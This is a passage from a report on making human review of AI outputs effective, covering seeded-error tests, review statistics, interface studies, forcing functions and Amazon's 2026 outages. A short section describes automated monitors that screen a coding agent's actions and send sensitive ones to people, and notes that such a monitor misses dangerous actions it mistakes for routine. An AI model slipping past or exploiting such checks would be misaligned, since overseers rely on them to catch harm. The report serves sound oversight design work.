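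With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 12% to 32%. This is nearly as precise as the auditor's recheck of 400 real cases, for much less work. It is enough to show that reviewers miss most of these errors, but not whether a modest change has helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, the organisation would need about 290 seeded errors before the change and 290 after it. The formula assumes that the results are independent. If one reviewer handled 30 of the 60, or the same trick appeared ten times, the true uncertainty is larger.

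Sixty is far too few for judging individual reviewers. If 12 reviewers each get five, and all have the same true catch rate of 20%, about four will catch none and about three will catch two or more, making them look at least twice as good as average. These differences would be due to chance, so they wouldn't justify disciplining the four or praising the three.

The errors must also never take effect. A projected gun that a screener misses is only an image, but a wrong dose planted in a medical note could reach a patient. The software has to restore the correct text as soon as the reviewer accepts the error, before anyone can act on it. It must also keep the planted version out of the patient's permanent record and any data used to train the next model.

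### Realism and difficulty

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends as much on how easy the errors are to spot as on the reviewers. Axon offers an optional feature that inserts absurd sentences into AI-drafted police reports, and these are the easiest kind of seeded error to catch. Even so, Axon's chief executive conceded that most police agencies said they wouldn't use the feature, according to Stanley (2024) in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. The safeguards also need testing. EFF (2025) reports that on at least three occasions, a bug let officers bypass safeguards meant to make them read the draft.

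*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors graded from subtle to blatant in scientific papers, and nearly every AI reviewer caught more of them as they became more blatant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of inserting a mistake. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, since a medical note that omits an allergy contains no wrong entry to notice. A test without planted omissions could therefore make review look better than it is. Litvak also warns that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

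The safest source of test errors is the AI's own past mistakes, collected from complaints, appeals and rechecked samples, and planted in the proportions in which they occur. This still leaves out mistakes that nobody has ever found. Giving the same test to a few experts with plenty of time helps show whether the errors can be detected. If the experts catch 55 of the 60 errors and the working reviewers catch 12, the files contained enough evidence, and the shortfall has to do with the reviewers' skills or working conditions. If the experts catch only 15, most of the errors can't be detected from the files.

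Even a mature programme has trouble with realism. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% looked wrong. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the images projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% looked wrong, compared with 8% of those projected onto a bag. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, but they worry that screeners may learn to look for signs of projection instead of weapons. The equivalent sign in AI review might be a patient whose name appears nowhere else, or an error in an otherwise unusually tidy output.

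### When staff expect a test

Reviewers who suspect a test tend to look harder, so Pistillo and colleagues think that tests with seeded errors probably overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary work. This is a serious problem for an occasional audit, where reviewers can be careful for a week. In a continuous programme, reviewers always expect a test, so the extra care becomes part of how they work. The measured rate then describes actual practice, but only while the programme runs.

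Planted errors may themselves improve review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which experts lost vigilance because an automated system was reliably right, and regained it when the system's reliability varied. It recommends seeded errors partly to keep reviewers attentive. An organisation that plants enough errors to keep reviewers alert can't assume that the catch rate it measures applied before it started planting them, or would last if it stopped.

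Staff usually find out about secret tests, and this can do lasting damage to trust. It is fairer to announce the programme but not the timing, show reviewers the error soon after they miss it, and report results by team. Tests should also be part of a normal workload. If a reviewer has six minutes for a 15-minute check and misses a seeded error, that is evidence that the schedule is too tight. The EDPS warns organisations against making such reviewers scapegoats for failures in the wider system.

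Reviewers will also warn each other. Once someone mentions that the test case has a missing signature, the next reviewers will catch it, so the test needs many different errors, each used only a few times.

### Combining the methods

A sensible first step is a few days of observation, because otherwise the analyst won't know which events in the log are meaningful. The analyst can then use the log to measure how common each practice is, and conformance checking to find the skipped steps. Seeding errors or rechecking samples gives the catch rate. Interviews are most useful after that, to ask about cases where the methods give different results.

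If a team skips official steps but catches most of the errors, its workaround may be better than the procedure, as with the physician who takes paper notes. When a team follows every step but catches few errors, its members may be opening files without reading them, or the files may lack what they need. Review times can also distinguish the two teams that could have produced the 20% catch rate at the start of this section. Reviewers who read everything but rarely object will spend a similar time on similar cases, while those who read one case in five will have a few long times and many very short ones.

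These comparisons work only while staff have no reason to make the record look better. Staged compliance means performing the actions that a log records without doing the checking they are supposed to represent. It can happen without any intention to deceive. In its discussion of automated hiring, the ICO describes processes in which managers weigh up successful candidates' scores, profiles and answers, but click to reject others only because their automated scores were low. The log shows a human decision in both cases.

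Monitoring can make reviewers habitually follow the procedure only on paper. Suppose managers publish each team's fitness score, and a team at 0.5 starts opening every file and pasting a stock sentence into the reasons field. Its fitness rises to 1, but its catch rate stays at 20%. If managers then require each file to stay open for 15 minutes, reviewers can open ten at once and answer email. An analyst could notice that 70 files at 15 minutes each add up to 17.5 hours in a seven-hour day. But if the software is changed to ignore idle time, reviewers will move the mouse to appear active.

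The record becomes less reliable with each round of monitoring. Before monitoring began, a court could see that nobody had opened the file. Afterwards it sees that the file was open for 15 minutes and that someone wrote a reason, so a claimant will find it much harder to prove that nobody read it. Tests with seeded errors are harder to pass without reading the file, since a reviewer has to find the mistake or at least recognise the test. They can also expose staged reviews elsewhere. If fitness jumps in the month when managers start publishing it but the catch rate for seeded errors doesn't change, people are probably opening the extra files just for the log.

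## Redesigning the procedure

An employer that measures a catch rate of 20% knows its reviews aren't working but doesn't yet know what to change. The right remedy depends on the cause, and some remedies have much better evidence than others.

### Changing the tool with the people who use it

When a workaround serves the purpose of the official step, the simplest remedy is to make it official. The invented clinic could let physicians check drafts in the evening if they make short notes during each visit, and add a field to the software for those notes. It would also have to drop the rule about reading each draft immediately, because otherwise physicians would have two procedures to work around. However, a habit that one careful physician finds useful could become a compulsory field that others fill with stock phrases such as "as discussed".

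If no workaround is worth adopting, the employer can redesign the tool with its users. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. An AI had marked 82 answers, and participants had 20 minutes to check them, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

Most graders began by regrading every answer, which they found slow and frustrating. One explained that the answers were laid out like an exam, so "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". They then decided it was better to check a selection, such as answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and answers where an AI mistake would make a student fail. Some preferred answers that were easy or fun to check.

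The groups then designed interfaces on paper. All four included ways to sort or group the answers, and two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers, because having a button beside each one encourages people to grade them all. This is clever, but it removes the only sign of which answers somebody looked at, so the software would need to record that another way.

The participants wanted to understand their role and how the AI reached its marks, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues and the AI. The researchers combined these wishes with a theory of what makes work satisfying into twelve points for designers to consider. Some of the participants' wishes conflict with careful review. One group wanted the AI to appear as a penguin that dances at good answers, and the researchers warn that a human-like AI may increase bias. Nobody measured how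 many errors people caught with any of the designs, so the workshops provide ideas without evidence that they work.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tried several such ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week and could skip most of the 2,493 interactions. After six weeks they called the work repetitive, and they didn't know whether their comments changed anything. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

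| Change | How tutors responded |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations | Valued the control and picked more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Felt "a sense of community" |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcomed them but wanted them more often |
| One revision of the AI's instructions, based on tutors' feedback | Saw more point in the work but wanted continuous revisions |
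| A button to save a conversation for later | Said little about it, though one used it to collect cases to discuss with others |
| Messages to students | Used it for more direct help, though one wrote corrections meant for the AI |

The sharing page is an example of adopting a workaround. Tutors said they had already been passing around anonymised conversations through private channels, and the page gave them an official place to do it.

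Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes. But all but one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, perhaps because the sharing page made them notice what was missing. The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study didn't test whether they noticed more of the AI's mistakes.

Tutors also needed a standard for what counted as a mistake, which better screens couldn't provide. One tutor saw a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another, and tutors gave inconsistent feedback because nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the provider has to decide this, since otherwise the decision falls to whichever tutor opens the conversation. That decision should come before any redesign of the interface, because nobody can calculate a catch rate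 without a standard.

### Fewer reviews, chosen better

When people approve AI outputs out of habit, an employer can ask them to review fewer of them, but more carefully. Whether this catches more errors depends on how well those outputs are chosen.

Suppose a team has 1,000 minutes for 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A one-minute glance catches 10% of the wrong outputs it covers, and a five-minute review catches 50%. The team can glance at everything or review a fifth of the cases for five minutes each:

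| How the team spends 1,000 minutes | Wrong outputs among those reviewed | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, one minute each | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 200 cases chosen at random, five minutes each | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 200 cases chosen well, five minutes each | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| 200 cases chosen badly, five minutes each | 4 | 2 | 48 |

With these numbers, a random fifth does no better than a glance at everything. Selective review wins only if

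share of the errors in the selected cases > catch rate of a short check ÷ catch rate of a long one

Here that is 10% ÷ 50%, or 20%. If a glance caught 20% of errors, the selected fifth would have to contain more than 40% of all errors. Good selection might also improve reviewers' attention, because 15% of the outputs they see would be wrong instead of 5%, and people pay better attention when errors are more common.

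One workshop participant suggested starting with the outputs about which the AI is least confident, but this fails when the AI is confidently wrong. It is safer to include every case in which a mistake would do serious harm and to reserve some places for a random sample of the unselected cases. In the third row of the table, 20 of the 800 unselected outputs are wrong, so a random sample of 40 would contain about one error, which reviewers would catch half the time. With so few errors caught, it could take months to discover that the selection was failing.

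*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. A small AI model checked each action a coding agent was about to take, approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person. A developer who gets 100 approval prompts a day would then have ten to read. But nobody would see a dangerous action that the model had mistaken for a routine one.

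Zhou dropped the prototype when Anthropic released its own automated check for Claude Code. He still reviews by hand when the agent comments on other people's code, and an engineer at the software company Gusto does the same for work on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, one engineer set the check not to approve messages to other people. These accounts show where some engineers still think human review is worth the delay, but Anthropic published them and presumably chose customers who liked the product. The Claude Code experiment is therefore better evidence of how many dangerous commands such a check catches.

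A check can also apply fixed rules. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service from Amazon's cloud division that uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to block agents' actions that violate a company's policies. Rules suit a policy such as "no refund above $500 without a manager's approval". They are much less useful for deciding whether a medical note is accurate, because nobody can write a rule that defines accuracy.

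The law sometimes rules out selective review. Under California's SB 1120, a health insurer can't review only a fifth of its medical refusals and let software issue the rest. It could still let software approve straightforward requests and give its doctors more time for the refusals.

### Steps that make reviewers think first

Another approach keeps the person in each decision but adds steps that make it harder to accept the AI's answer automatically. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. Reviewers might have to give their own answer before they see the AI's, or wait for the AI's answer to appear.

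The best-known experiment is from 2021. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed the answers of 199 people online who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. The three thinking-first designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results combine them:

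| Help from the AI | Picked the right ingredient, all questions | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Thinking-first steps | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The steps that made people think first more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Across all the questions, the steps made no significant difference. The averages imply that people did a little worse with the steps when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72% without them.

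That would matter a lot with a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 97% of the time and the same differences hold, thinking first lowers accuracy by about five points on the cases the AI gets right and raises it by 19 points on the other 3%, so overall accuracy falls by more than four points. The experiment didn't test the five-point loss, which may be partly chance, and an employer may care far more about the errors the step prevents than the ones it causes. Still, it would be rash to assume that the step improves decisions overall.

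Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant test in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most. *Who Does What?* notes findings that forcing steps can make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors' fatigue with alerts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

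The 2021 participants also spent only about 15 minutes on the task. A reviewer who has to enter a judgement before seeing each of 70 AI outputs a day may soon enter "approve" every time and then look at the AI's recommendation. So these steps probably work better on a few selected cases than on a whole queue.

Making the check easier may be more durable. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A paragraph explaining why the AI scribe recorded a drug doesn't meet that condition, but a link to the ten seconds of audio in which the patient mentioned it probably does.

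### Rewards that leave time to check

Managers who reward speed can pair the count of finished cases with an audited measure of accuracy, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests. But the audit has to find enough errors to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

The conscientious reviewer from the 420-minute day handles 70 cases and misses 1.7 errors a day, or about 34 errors over 20 working days. An auditor who rechecks 2% of the cases will find 0.7 of those errors on average, and none in about half the months. If a reviewer misses half as many, the auditor will find none in about seven months out of ten. Paying reviewers by the audit would therefore mostly reward luck. In a team of 12, the auditor would find about eight errors a month on average if everyone worked like the first reviewer, and about four if everyone worked like the second. That comparison is more useful, though still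 noisy. A team score also gives each member less reason to be careful, since colleagues share the consequences.

The time allowed for the official check matters more if the check doesn't fit into the working day. An employer can set the allowance by timing people as they do the full check on easy and hard cases. Averages from the log would be too low because they include everyone who was already hurrying.

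The time allowed per case also has to change with the mix of cases. Suppose easy cases take 4 minutes, hard ones take 15, and a fifth are hard. The average is 6.2 minutes, so a reviewer can finish 67 cases in 420 minutes. If software takes over the easy cases, the average rises to 15 minutes and the reviewer can finish only 28. If the manager keeps the target at 67, the reviewer has about 6 minutes for each hard case, which is too little to check it properly.

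A third change is to require the same effort to accept as to reject. Reviewers could choose a reason from a short list either way, such as "income matches payslip" or "income differs from payslip". At ten seconds each, that adds about 12 minutes to a day of 70 cases. The change mainly removes the extra effort of disagreeing. It doesn't prove that reviewers checked the case, since they can still pick the top reason every time.

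There don't seem to be any published trials of these three changes in AI review. It wouldn't be especially difficult for an employer to assign the changes to half its teams at random and compare how many seeded errors each half catches. Detecting a moderate improvement would take roughly 300 seeded errors in each half, and more if members of the same team tend to make the same mistakes.

### Bringing hidden use into the open

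The usual advice for dealing with hidden use is to supply an approved tool and let staff report problems without punishment. The employer first has to find out what staff were using their own tools for. Garner Health has given Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected it to the company's main systems. It uses fairly standard workflows and monitors what people do. Vorwerck doesn't report whether Garner's staff still use other tools, which an employer considering the same policy would want to know.

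The eight tutors provide limited evidence about how to get people to talk about their workarounds. They told researchers who didn't run the course, and so weren't their bosses, that they had been sharing privately. The new page replaced the private channels, and nobody seems to have punished the tutors for using them.

Aviation has tried this on a much larger scale. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional rule violations to NASA, which removes their names. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator usually won't fine them or suspend their licences. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A hospital could similarly protect a doctor who reports pasting a patient's name into a chatbot by mistake, but not one who sells the data.

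Such a promise fails if other incentives contradict it. Neely argues that when adoption figures shape careers, people share negative findings privately and leaders manage the programme on "filtered evidence". He would judge an AI programme by what happens to the first credible person who says the tool didn't help. This is a good test because colleagues will watch that case more closely than any policy.

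### Keeping a record without extra paperwork

The software that produces an AI output can save the output, the model version and the material the model used before review begins, and then save the reviewer's edits and the final text. This takes none of the reviewer's time. The reviewer has to type only the reasons for a decision, so it makes sense to ask for detailed reasons only where somebody is likely to need them, such as for refusals, large changes and high-risk approvals.

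California's SB 524 and an Axon setting are moving police departments toward keeping the first drafts of AI-written reports. But when a draft is unchanged, the reviewer may have found nothing to correct or may not have read it. The saved drafts are more useful if an auditor also rechecks a sample of reports, because the auditor can then see whether an error came from the AI or from the reviewer's edits.

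Automatic capture also has drawbacks. It stores more sensitive material for longer, and people may write less frankly if they know that managers can read every deletion. The tutors' university told students that tutors would review their conversations, removed the students' names and let them opt out. Employers that keep reviewers' edits should likewise tell the reviewers who can see them and why.

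### Amazon and the senior engineer's signature

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, and the company's response shows how hard it is to match a remedy to a cause. According to NDTV, which summarises Business Insider's report on internal documents, customers saw wrong delivery times on 2 March and Amazon lost 120,000 orders, partly due to its AI coding assistant, Q. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

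The Financial Times then reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, planned new safeguards. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting to discuss it.

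In a public reply on 11 March, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026) points out in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that this was Amazon's second public correction of the newspaper in three weeks.

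Business Insider's documents describe a different rule from the one in the Financial Times. For 90 days, engineers changing any of about 335 systems that directly affect customers would need two reviewers, written documentation and an automated check against Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Amazon's denial and these documents could both be accurate if the extra approvals applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not they were made with AI.

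The reported sign-off rule would be a poor remedy for the incidents, whether or not Amazon adopted it. According to Amazon, the AI contributed bad advice, which a senior engineer reviewing a code change might never see. The change behind the 5 March outage had skipped an existing approval, so requiring another would have helped only if the software blocked releases without it. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted work also gives engineers a reason not to mention that they used AI.

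The rule would also move the bottleneck to the senior engineers. Suppose eight junior and mid-level engineers each make five changes a week, and two senior engineers split the reviews, spending half an hour on each change. Each senior engineer then spends ten hours a week on reviews. If AI doubled the number of changes, that would rise to 20 hours, and a sixfold increase, like the rise in saved changes during Amazon's Prime Video sprint, would bring it to 60. Long before that, the senior engineers would start skimming or the changes would pile up.

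PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* complains that Amazon wants this extra oversight with fewer people. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, but the first 14,000 were mostly middle managers, so it isn't clear how many experienced reviewers it lost. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that by June, Amazon's top security engineer was arguing that human review breaks down under repetition because people "are not terribly consistent".

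The 90-day reset looks better designed, because it targeted changes based on the damage they could do and combined human review with automated checks. No public figures appear to show whether incidents declined on those 335 systems compared with the rest, so the reset's effect is unknown.

### Stricter enforcement or more discretion

The 5 March outage is a good argument for stricter enforcement. People who skip a step usually see no harm from it, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. If the software won't release a change without approval, nobody has to rely on an engineer's judgement late on a busy evening. A firm rule can also protect workers, since a nurse whose boss tells her to work faster can reply that the system won't allow it.

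The case for discretion is that whoever writes the procedure can't foresee every situation. Allegheny County's call screeners, for example, needed the freedom to depart from scores that were wrong. Faas and colleagues also draw on work distinguishing a person who must approve every output from one who watches the system and steps in when needed. They argue that someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight.

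But the two oversight studies also give a reason to limit discretion. Some workshop participants chose to check the easiest or most enjoyable answers, and tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations. The most dangerous errors may well be in dull cases. So reviewers should have considerable freedom in how they check a case, but less freedom to skip the riskiest ones.

Enforcement works best when software can recognise the required step and skipping it could cause irreversible damage. An approval before a release meets both conditions, but "read the note carefully" doesn't, and enforcing it would only lead people to keep the file open and move the mouse. The invented clinic could let physicians check most of a draft when and how they like, but hold back any change to a drug dose until a physician has confirmed it against the recording or the patient's prescription. The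 hold would need an emergency override that records who used it and why. If physicians used the override ten times a day, the clinic should reconsider where it had put the hold.
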